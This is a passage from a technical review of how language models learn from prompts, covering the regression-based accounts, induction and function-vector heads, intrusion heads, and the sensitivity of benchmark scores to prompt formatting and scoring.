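On this view, a prompt can mislead a model the way a bad dataset misleads a statistician. The pair (2, −3) changed the prediction from 6 to 2.4 because the algorithm worked properly on a corrupted example. Garg and colleagues similarly added random noise to the outputs in the prompt. Their model's errors mostly followed those of least squares, including a known rise in error when the number of examples is close to the number of unknowns, followed by a fall as more examples are added. Extra demonstrations can therefore temporarily increase error even when the model has no trouble reading the prompt.

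A model can also make errors when the examples in the prompt are correct, if its algorithm has settings that suit only the training prompts. In the worked example, the step size of 0.2 suited inputs of 1 and 2. With the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same doubling rule, one step gives a weight of 8 and a prediction of 24 for the input 3, because the fixed step is four times too large for these inputs.

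The effects of punctuation and stray sentences are harder to fit into this account, because regression prompts contain neither. The copying step suggests one possible explanation. If early layers must match each label to its input, an unfamiliar separator could disrupt the matching, so that later layers receive incorrect pairs. An irrelevant sentence would matter to the extent that early layers encode it as something like a demonstration. None of these regression experiments tested either idea.

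### Failures on shifted inputs

Garg and colleagues' model had the weakness that the scaled example predicts. With 40 examples, tripling the inputs raised the error from 0.0006 to 0.58, and dividing them by three raised it to 0.30. Tripling the function's weights raised it to just 0.028. Other changes raised the error only slightly. For example, when every example came from one region of the input space and the test input from another, the error with 40 examples was 0.004.

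In 2023, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested larger departures from the training inputs. They trained transformers with 12 and 16 layers on ten-number inputs centred on zero, then tested them on inputs with each coordinate centred on 2 or 4. A typical training input lies about 3.2 from the origin, while the shifts moved the centre by about 6.3 and 12.6. The functions stayed linear, so least squares would have solved the shifted problems exactly from ten examples with noiseless outputs. The transformers got somewhat worse under the smaller shift and stopped learning from the examples under the larger one.

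The researchers ran the same tests on a simpler network whose design makes it ignore the order of the examples. The simpler network was less accurate on familiar inputs and became erratic under the smaller shift, even though ignoring order should have helped, since the correct answer does not depend on it. Accuracy on familiar inputs also did not predict which models would perform better on shifted ones.

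These failures mean that the transformers had learned an approximation to least squares that held near their training data, rather than the exact calculation a statistics package runs. Similarly, von Oswald and colleagues' single layer got worse on larger inputs at the same rate as gradient descent with a fixed step size. Zhang and colleagues proved that linear attention tolerates several kinds of shift but not a change in the distribution of inputs, and that training on a variety of input distributions does not fix this. In their experiments, larger transformers with the usual non-linear parts handled this change better, especially after varied training. The 2023 failures therefore do not show a fixed limit on transformers.

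### When small transformers memorise and when they generalise

The small models of Xie and colleagues and of Tong and colleagues were trained on only a few tasks and could not learn new ones directly, but Garg and colleagues' models succeeded after training on thousands or millions of functions. Two recent studies suggest that much of this difference comes from the number of training tasks.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on linear regression, a classification problem and a game of balls and urns. In the game, each prompt lists the colours of balls drawn from one urn, and the model predicts the next colour. The researchers varied the number of urns used in training and compared the model with two ideal predictors. The "memorising" predictor estimates which training urn probably produced the draws and uses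 that urn's proportions. The "generalising" predictor allows for every possible urn and relies on the colours drawn so far. If there are eight possible colours and three of the first eight balls are red, it gives red a probability of (3 + 1)/(8 + 8), or 25%.

The memorising predictor performs task selection, while the generalising predictor learns from the prompt. Both are Bayesian and differ only in their priors. The memorising predictor's prior covers just the tasks in the training data, and the generalising predictor's covers all the tasks that could have been in it. In all three settings, the models behaved like the memorising predictor when training contained few tasks and like the generalising one when it contained many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they generalised early in training and memorised later.

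To explain these changes, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a contest between accuracy and simplicity:

log-odds of memorising = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − C

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks. C is the penalty for its greater complexity, which grows with the number of tasks it must store. The constants γ and α govern how quickly evidence builds up. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the memorising predictor's advantage, and the model generalises. Later, the advantage can become larger than the penalty. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs.

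The researchers fitted a formula with three free parameters to checkpoints from 11 training runs, and could then predict the models' outputs closely without looking at the weights. In regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance. It also correctly predicted that the time before a model reverts to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks. But the researchers chose settings in which two predictors explain nearly all of the models' behaviour, and they fitted the formula to behaviour on the training tasks. They also note that compressed file size is a crude measure of how hard something is for a transformer to implement.

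In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy looked for the circuits behind the two strategies. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains, which are random processes where the current symbol sets the odds for the next. To trace the circuits, they replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

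When the model generalised, an attention head found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and read off what had followed them. When it memorised, the second attention layer averaged information from the whole sequence into a single vector that identified the chain, and a feed-forward block used that vector to retrieve the chain's stored odds. The researchers confirmed the vector's role by taking it from a sequence of chain B and inserting it into a model reading a sequence of chain A. The model's predictions then fitted chain B.

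| Number of chains in training | Behaviour of the model |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises the chains and fails on new ones |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises to new chains, then reverts to memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | Keeps generalising |

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower boundary to a race between the two circuits. Slowing the formation of the generalising circuit roughly doubled this boundary, and helping the memorising circuit by giving the network the identity of the chain raised it tenfold. They attribute the upper boundary to limited capacity, mostly in the block that turns the vector into predictions. They estimated this boundary by extrapolating from how long models took to revert, and a second method gave a value nearer 5,000.

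The two studies disagree about the upper boundary. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no capacity limit, and they report a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, though they allow that the drift could take for ever if the two predictors become nearly identical. The studies agree that whether a small transformer selects a task or learns one depends on how many tasks it trained on and for how long. They are not fully independent, because Gautam Reddy co-wrote both.

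### From small transformers to language models

The main objection to this view is that most of its evidence comes from small models trained on synthetic tasks. Almost all of those tasks reward learning from the prompt, whereas language models train on text that rarely contains neat series of demonstrations. Garg and colleagues say it is an open question how far large language models learn this way, and von Oswald and colleagues expect their account to explain only a limited part of a complex process. The memorising results make it even harder to extrapolate to language models. The enormous variety of tasks in web text favours generalising, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that models with wider feed-forward blocks memorised more, and language models are very wide.

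The best reply is that standard training produced these algorithms, without anyone building them in, because they improved prediction. A model trained on text can also often predict better by working out a pattern from what came before. Larger models provide some direct evidence too. Garg and colleagues cite work in which GPT-3 reached non-trivial accuracy on small tables of data and on simple learning problems in one and two dimensions. Gibson and colleagues point out that both their circuits resemble mechanisms other researchers had proposed for large language models: heads that match and copy earlier text, and vectors that represent a task.

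This reply convincingly rules out the claim that transformers can only select from stored tasks, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that they learn by gradient descent. The generalising circuit in Gibson and colleagues' models looks up what followed earlier occurrences of a symbol, which is a way of learning from the prompt but has no obvious loss function or step size. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that such lookup could be a special case of gradient descent. The evidence for the memorising circuit is also incomplete, since according to Gibson and colleagues nobody had yet found the circuit that builds task vectors in a large language model.

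## The view that attention heads which copy text explain the effects

Researchers can easily test whether particular attention heads cause a prompt effect by disabling those heads and running the same prompt again. If the heads do cause the effect, it should shrink. Most of the evidence for the other two accounts is less direct, because it compares a model's answers with those of an ideal predictor.

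### Induction heads

The best-known example is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed as the main source of in-context learning. If token B followed token A earlier in the prompt and A now appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before and adds a record of A to B's vector.
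2. At the second A, the induction head compares a query made from A with the keys at earlier positions. B's key now contains the record of A, so B receives most of the weight.
3. The induction head's output raises the logit of B.

The second step needs the result of the first, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this. The rule works for any A and B. To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit.

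Literal copying can complete "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat", but it isn't enough for most few-shot prompts. In a sentiment prompt, "Sentiment:" has already appeared before both "positive" and "negative", so literal copying would make both labels more likely without choosing between them. That choice requires a looser match, between the new review and a similar earlier one. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads in large models match in this looser way and account for most in-context learning.

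Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This advantage rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. An advantage of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, on average. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models had shown little in-context learning, but they acquired it when the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. In small models without feed-forward blocks, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the advantage.

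The same change made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and the model gave "Potter" a lower probability after the change than before. A copying rule that helps on average will make predictions worse when the text departs from its earlier pattern.

The researchers had no results from switching heads off in large models. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models as only medium and correlational. Another ability that develops at the same time, such as using several layers together, could produce both the heads and the improvement in in-context learning.

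### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found heads that carry information about which task the demonstrations show. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the end of many few-shot prompts. Next, they shuffled the labels so that the demonstrations no longer showed the task, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They chose the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks and added up those heads' average outputs for a given task t:

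vₜ = Σₕ āₕ(t)

The sum vₜ is the function vector. The researchers tested it by adding it to the running vector at the last position, about a third of the way through the network. They used six simple tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, and counted only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten good demonstrations.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector |
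|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 33% | 91% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

The vector even works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completes 'The word "x", means' with an antonym of x, but with the antonym vector added, it did so 55% of the time. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer. A function vector resembles the selected task in the Bayesian account in that it identifies a task that other parts of the network can already carry out.

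Todd and colleagues also tried the vectors on 20 other prompt templates with different prefixes and separators. GPT-J's accuracy averaged 76% with shuffled labels, compared with 91% under the original template, and 40% with no demonstrations, compared with 58%. They call this similar performance, but it is 15 to 18 points lower and varied much more. Every template received the same vector for a given task, so failure to identify the task cannot fully explain the differences. The format must also affect how later layers use the vector, or how strongly the rest of the prompt competes with it.

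### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for both behaviours and took the top 2% on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. A typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function vector score.

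Because of this correlation, experiments that switch heads off can give misleading results. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell, as earlier studies had reported. They then repeated the test while keeping the top function vector heads working. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two tests grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

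The result is consistent with the findings of Olsson and colleagues, who measured loss at later tokens rather than few-shot accuracy. When Yin and Steinhardt used the loss measure on models with at least 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads, though the difference was less clear in larger models. Researchers had used "in-context learning" for two different abilities: predicting the many repeated names and phrases in an ordinary long passage, which literal copying can do, and applying a relation to a new word, as a list of antonyms requires.

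The two kinds of head may still be related through how they develop during training. In seven models from Pythia, a family of open research models with saved training checkpoints, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had high induction scores earlier, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. However, this does not explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores. They also consider whether function vector heads combine induction with something else, but the importance of function vector heads with low induction scores counts against that idea. Testing the first conjecture would require preventing induction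 heads from forming and checking whether function vector heads still develop.

### Late heads that copy false labels

Copying can also explain some errors caused by wrong demonstrations. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 demonstrations in which all inputs of each class carried the label of another class. Across 14 text-classification datasets, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 66% with correct labels and 37% with these wrong ones.

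The researchers then applied the model's final output step to the running vector at intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see what answer the model would give if it stopped there. Accuracy was similar for true and false demonstrations up to about layer 13 of 28, then diverged sharply. With false demonstrations, the answer after 16 layers was better than the final one on all but one dataset. Removing only the attention heads in the later layers raised accuracy from 37% to 48%, about as much as removing those layers entirely. Removing only their feed-forward blocks had almost no effect.

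This pointed to heads in the later layers. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier inputs from the same class as the new input, which they called false induction heads. They picked the top five using a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. These heads raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while random sets of heads showed no preference on average. Disabling the five, about 1% of GPT-J's heads, narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false demonstrations by an average of 39% on the 14 real datasets and barely affected accuracy with true demonstrations.

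This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the error, because disabling them narrowed the gap on datasets that weren't used to choose them. But most of the gap remained. When only half the labels were false, disabling the same heads narrowed the gap by just 15% on average and widened it on some datasets. Disabling a head meant setting its output to zero, which can itself disrupt a model if that output is normally far from zero.

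### Contextual entrainment

Induction heads need a cue, such as an earlier copy of the current token. Niu and colleagues found that tokens in a prompt become more likely even without such a cue, and called this contextual entrainment. They built their prompts from a dataset of facts about relations such as a country's capital or a fruit's colour. Each prompt combined added text with a question, and they recorded the logits of the correct answer and of a token from the added text. The added text was a fact about the same relation, a fact about an unrelated relation, a false statement, or a single random word.

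In all five models tested, which had up to 13 billion parameters, the token from the added text became more likely, even with a random word such as "Promotion". Its probability was usually between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 at first, and the added text could increase it by a factor of 10 to 100.

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When placed before a question about which continent Greece is in, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia". A rule that only copied tokens would not depend on whether the sentence was true. Niu and colleagues therefore describe entrainment as a mechanical effect whose strength depends partly on meaning.

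To find the heads responsible, they gave every head in Llama-3.1-8B an on–off switch and used gradient descent to choose which to turn off. The search rewarded a larger gap between the logits of the correct and distracting tokens, with a penalty to keep the number of selected heads small. For capital-city questions, it selected 36 of the 1,024 heads. The results below are for facts that the search did not use.

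| Measure | No added text | Distracting text | Distracting text, 36 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of correct token | 19.5 | 20.7 | 21.2 |
| Logit of distracting token | 8.8 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Gap | 10.8 | 7.7 | 13.2 |
| Rank of distracting token | 1,757 | 38 | 1,290 |

Switching off the heads removed the distracting token's gain in logit. It also made the gap wider than it had been with no added text, as one might expect from a search that rewarded a wide gap.

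The model kept most of its few-shot ability with the entrainment heads switched off. With two demonstrations, the right translation was among its top three tokens 93% of the time, down from 94%, and for spelling correction the figure fell from 95% to 92%. The heads that promote stray words therefore seem to be largely separate from those that few-shot tasks need. However, the search found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each of 15 relations, with only some overlap, so an engineer would need to know what users would ask before choosing which heads to switch off.

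### Why the correct answer loses support

Entrainment explains why the logit of a stray word rises, but the correct answer's logit can also fall. Kukreja and colleagues studied this in five open base models. Across their factual dataset, text containing the answer raised the correct logit by only 0.5 to 1.0, compared with 4.8 for the question about Germany's capital. The average effects of irrelevant text were also more mixed than that example suggests. The table gives the change in the correct token's logit and in its lead over the strongest rival.

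| Model | Short text: logit | Short text: lead | Long text: logit | Long text: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

A model's answer depends more on the correct logit's lead over its strongest rival than on the correct logit alone. In Llama, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct logit by 1.45 but the lead by only 0.28, because the strongest rival's logit fell too. Paragraphs of about 100 tokens reduced the lead more in every model.

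The evidence is against the view that attention heads which copy text cause the effects. Kukreja and colleagues identified heads that copy words from the added text to the final position and blocked these heads' access to that text. In four of the five models, this changed the correct answer's logit by about 0.01 or less. Blocking the heads also made most of the models worse at using text that contained the answer.

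They therefore searched for heads that lose support for the answer while attending to the added text. The intrusion score of a head h is

s(h) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ · max(0, Dᵢ(question alone) − Dᵢ(with irrelevant text))

Here aᵢ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the final position to the irrelevant text in example i. Dᵢ is the head's support for the correct token, measured by how far its output points towards that token. If 40% of a head's attention goes to the added text and its support for "Berlin" falls from 1.5 to 0.5, that example contributes 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 to the score. A head scores zero if it doesn't attend to the text or if its support for the correct token stays the same. The heads with the highest scores are called intrusion heads.

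A head's output is a sum over positions, so Kukreja and colleagues could split it into the part from the added text and the part from everything else, mainly the question. The table shows how each part, summed over 20 intrusion heads, changed when they added a short irrelevant text. The values are raw projections, so their sizes are not comparable between models or with the logits above.

| Model | Correct token, from added text | Correct token, from the rest | Stray words, from added text | Stray words, from the rest |
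|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.07 | −0.32 | +2.19 | +0.13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00 | −0.66 | +1.51 | +0.70 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.04 | −2.91 | +5.22 | +1.86 |

The added text, including the word "Computers", contributes almost nothing for or against the correct answer, "Berlin". The answer loses support because the question contributes less, partly because attention to the new sentence reduces attention elsewhere. But in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the largest loss was in the contribution from the final position, whose vector had already changed in earlier layers. Information about Germany was still available at the word "Germany".

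Compared with neutral filler text of the same length, the irrelevant text still increased support for the stray words, but the difference in support for the correct answer was much smaller. Much of the correct answer's loss of support may therefore come from adding text of any kind to the prompt.

### Masking ten heads

The split suggests blocking intrusion heads from attending to the added text. If a is the share of a head's attention on that text and U is the rest of the head's output, the masked output is U/(1 − a), because the softmax redistributes the blocked attention. If 20% of a head's attention is on the text, masking removes that part of its output and increases the rest by a quarter.

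Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, after excluding heads that retrieve answers from useful text. They selected the heads once, on factual questions, and used the same ones on four other tasks: two sets of arithmetic problems, HotpotQA (questions over Wikipedia passages) and PubMedQA (questions over medical abstracts). The mask recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distracting text, ranging from 49% to 63% across tasks. The PubMedQA figure is uncertain because the main results give 63% but a breakdown in the appendix gives 45%, which would lower the overall average to 52%.

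When the researchers repeated the search separately on each task, they found at least nine of the same ten heads every time. The entrainment heads, by contrast, differed between questions about capitals and questions about fruit.

The mask's effect on accuracy was less consistent. These are the HotpotQA results for two models, which scored 68% and 72% with no distracting passages.

| Model and number of distracting passages | No intervention | Ten heads masked | Oracle |
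|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 | 44% | 44% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 6 | 22% | 56% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 | 18% | 47% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 | 40% | 42% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B, 6 | 30% | 59% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B, 8 | 24% | 58% | 68% |

With the mask, both models did better with six distracting passages than with four, which would be unexpected if the mask only removed interference. The large gains are also hard to reconcile with the measurements on short factual prompts, where masking the ten heads in Llama raised the correct answer's logit by only about 0.01, compared with average losses of 1.45 and 1.88. Small effects might accumulate over long prompts and answers of several tokens, or the mask might help for some other reason. The accuracy gains show that intervening on these heads is useful, but they do not confirm that the mechanism measured on short prompts causes most of the damage.

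The oracle replaces the entire running vector at the final position with the one from a run without the distracting text, so it needs a clean copy of the prompt. It recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement happens with only two layers left to run, when the clean vector should already contain most of the answer. The high recovery is therefore weak evidence about attention heads, and mainly shows that the last layers can still produce a good answer from a good vector.

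The mask also requires someone to mark which text is irrelevant. When a prompt contained both useful and irrelevant text, stopping 20 intrusion heads from attending to either kind lowered the correct answer's probability in three of the five models.

### What the heads leave unexplained

These studies provide much more evidence about added text and wrong labels than about formatting. If induction explains the effects, replacing every colon with a double bar should do little harm, because the end of the prompt still matches the earlier records, while replacing only the last colon should weaken the match. None of the studies tested this, and only Todd and colleagues' templates provide evidence on how the heads' behavior depends on format.

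Most of the models are also several years old and small by 2026 standards. Function vectors worked in a model with 70 billion parameters, and the oracle worked in models of 32 to 72 billion, but the results for the ten-head mask come only from models of about 7 or 8 billion. The roles of heads can change with model size, as Yin and Steinhardt found for induction. They can also change with further training, since the ten-head sets for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B share only six heads.

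Researchers choose the score that defines each kind of head, so even the names of the heads need to be interpreted with care. Kukreja and colleagues present intrusion heads as distinct from entrainment heads because the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama include none of the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities. This is weak evidence, because two random sets of those sizes would share 0.7 heads on average and none about half the time. The difference in position is more convincing, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

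Locating a head also doesn't tell us what the network computes with its output. A function vector can make a model produce antonyms, but it doesn't explain how later layers find the opposite of a word. It also doesn't show whether the demonstrations selected a stored task or helped to build a new one, so function vectors are compatible with both other accounts. Similarly, the intrusion score identifies heads whose support for the answer weakens, but it doesn't explain why training left them vulnerable.

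Induction heads plausibly form because names and phrases recur in ordinary text, and copying them lowers the training loss. The same reasoning could explain entrainment, since a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again. But it would not explain why false statements have a stronger effect than true ones.

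## How much formatting changes results, and how much of that is scoring

Changing a prompt's format can change the reported score in two ways. It can change the model's answer, which is what accounts of in-context learning try to explain, or it can leave the answer correct but make it harder for the scoring software to recognise. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups reported that scores differed by tens of points between prompts with the same meaning. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of this difference comes from scoring.

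### A grammar of equivalent formats

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a grammar that generates formats an ordinary user might choose. A basic field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar joins fields with a newline, a double bar or other spacing. For multiple-choice questions, it also varies the option labels (A, 1 or i) and the marks around them.

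Two formats count as equivalent if they arrange the same descriptors in the same structure, so only casing, separators, spacing and option labels can differ. Extra rules exclude unnatural combinations, and if the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. For formats p₁ to pₙ and a dataset D,

spread = maxᵢ accuracy(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ accuracy(pᵢ, D)

Testing more formats can never reduce the spread. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Some spread would also appear by chance. If ten formats each had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors, their scores on 1,000 questions would typically span about five points. In practice, the spread from chance should be smaller, because every format is tested on the same questions.

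Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 evaluations. To save computation, the researchers' tool, FormatSpread, uses Thompson sampling, a method for deciding which of many uncertain options to test next:

1. Each format starts with a beta distribution over its possible accuracy, centred on the accuracy of the task's original format.
2. In each round, the tool draws one random value from every format's distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions.
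3. The results update that format's distribution, and the next round begins.
4. After half the budget, the tool switches to testing the format with the lowest draw, to find the worst one.

If the original format scores 60%, every format starts with Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 0.6. A format that then gets 16 of 20 questions right moves to Beta(23.5, 9), with a mean of 0.72, and one that gets 8 right moves to Beta(15.5, 17), with a mean of 0.48. The first will usually produce the higher draw, so the search for the best format uses most of its evaluations on promising candidates. With 51,200 evaluations, Thompson sampling came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the evaluations equally between formats came within four.

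### Results on 53 tasks

Sclar and colleagues tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five demonstrations per prompt. They scored the models in two ways. In ranking accuracy, the model's answer is the valid option to which it gives the highest probability. In exact prefix matching, the model generates text, which is correct if it begins with the expected answer, ignoring differences in casing and spacing.

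| Models | Formats per task | Scoring | Median spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 and Falcon models | 10 | Ranking | 7.5 |
| LLaMA-2 and Falcon models | 10 | Prefix matching | 12–28, depending on the model |
| LLaMA-2-70B, one demonstration | 320 | Ranking | 17.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 320 | Prefix matching | 6.4 |

The largest differences were far above the median. The paper's most prominent figure is a 76-point difference for LLaMA-2-13B, and in the wider search, LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy varied by 88 points on one task.

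The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, the other model led by at least two points under another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant. When two formats were compared, the one that worked better for one model also worked better for another in only 56–61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This counts against the idea that the bad formats are simply harder to read, because then they should be bad for every model.

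Scoring accounts for some of the spread in these results. A single change, such as a different separator, moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases under prefix matching and 11% under ranking. The researchers also measured how often a model's output matched any valid option, right or wrong. Across formats and tasks, the correlation between this share and accuracy was 0.64–0.76 in the LLaMA-2 models and 0.93–0.96 in the Falcon models. Many low scores therefore came from outputs that matched none of the options. Some of these outputs may have been rambling and others correct answers in unexpected words, but the measure can't distinguish between the two.

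Ranking always picks a valid option, yet formatting still had large effects. In a task where the model classified passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so with the colons the model must have consistently favoured wrong labels. Oddly worded answers cannot explain that, though the model might have answered differently if allowed to write freely.

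Adding demonstrations did not remove the spread. For LLaMA-2-70B, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29 points with one demonstration and at least 31 with five. This is only weak evidence against the task-selection account, because Sclar and colleagues chose demonstrations at random, without checking how well the demonstrations identified the task.

### Rewording the instruction

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of instructions instead of the layout. GPT-3.5-Turbo generated about 5,000 paraphrases for 25 tasks, and annotators approved about 4,400. The researchers tested up to 16 open models on each task and added 14 tasks with paraphrases written by people. They measured how well the templates agreed about the ranking of models with Kendall's W:

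W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of templates, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks across templates, and R̄ is the average of those sums. If three models have the same ranks under two templates, the rank sums are 2, 4 and 6, and W is 1. If the second template reverses their order, every sum is 4, and W is 0.

On ten simple language tasks from a benchmark called LMENTRY, such as writing a word without a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench Hard, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. W may have been higher on the harder tasks because every BIG-bench Hard prompt included an example of the expected answer format, so exact string matching would reject fewer correct answers. But the tasks were also different, and only the 11 largest models were tested on the harder ones.

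Some tiny edits changed accuracy a lot. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the missing-letter task lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by an average of 28 points and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. The individual accuracies printed for this task are all multiples of 1/26 after rounding, which suggests one question per letter of the alphabet. If so, 46 points would be about 12 answers.

Some of the edits change the meaning. In a rhyming task, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8% with a comma after the target word and 85% with a colon. With a comma, a question such as 'Which word is a rhyme for "cat", "hat" or "dog"?' could be read as a request for a word that rhymes with any of the three. The colon makes it clear that "hat" and "dog" are the options, so a careful reader might also answer the two prompts differently.

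Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing many templates and summarizing the scores in a way that suits the purpose. A developer who will use one fixed template needs a model's best score, while someone releasing a general model should report its average. These two measures can lead to very different conclusions. On the same rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B each scored 74% with their best template, the highest among the open models, but averaged 17% and 15% across templates.

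### One character between demonstrations

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made an even smaller change, varying only the character that separates one demonstration from the next. They tried 30 symbols and scored the models with EleutherAI's evaluation harness, the software behind a public leaderboard. These are the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

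| Model | Best | Worst | Mean | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (newline) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% | 18.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% | 45.6 |

The spread can misrepresent the typical effect. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 8.8 points, but the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. For most separators, its score was much closer to 70% than to 33%. Llama-3.1-8B instead had a high outlier. It scored 12 points above its average with the newline, the usual separator, so a standard test would overstate how well it copes with other separators. Su and colleagues also found that choosing the right separator could put any of the models they compared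 in first place.

The effect persisted when the labels gave no clue to the answer. On Banking77, which asks for the intent behind a bank customer's message, the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "class_00". Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated the demonstrations, and the separator still mattered as the number of demonstrations rose from two to ten. This continued effect fits better with Xie and colleagues' theorem, in which a bad separator does further harm each time it appears, than with Tong and colleagues' rule that a repeated oddity does no more harm than a single one.

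A space also marks the end of a demonstration much less clearly than a newline does, so the model may have had trouble telling where each one ended. The evidence for this is fairly good. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up a key in a list of pairs, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Attention scores for the right key were 25% higher with newlines than with spaces. Adding a line that named the separator raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU accuracy from 50% to 64%, and Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from 30% to 58%. These are averages over separators, so they don't show whether accuracy varied less from one separator to another.

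### How a correct answer can score zero

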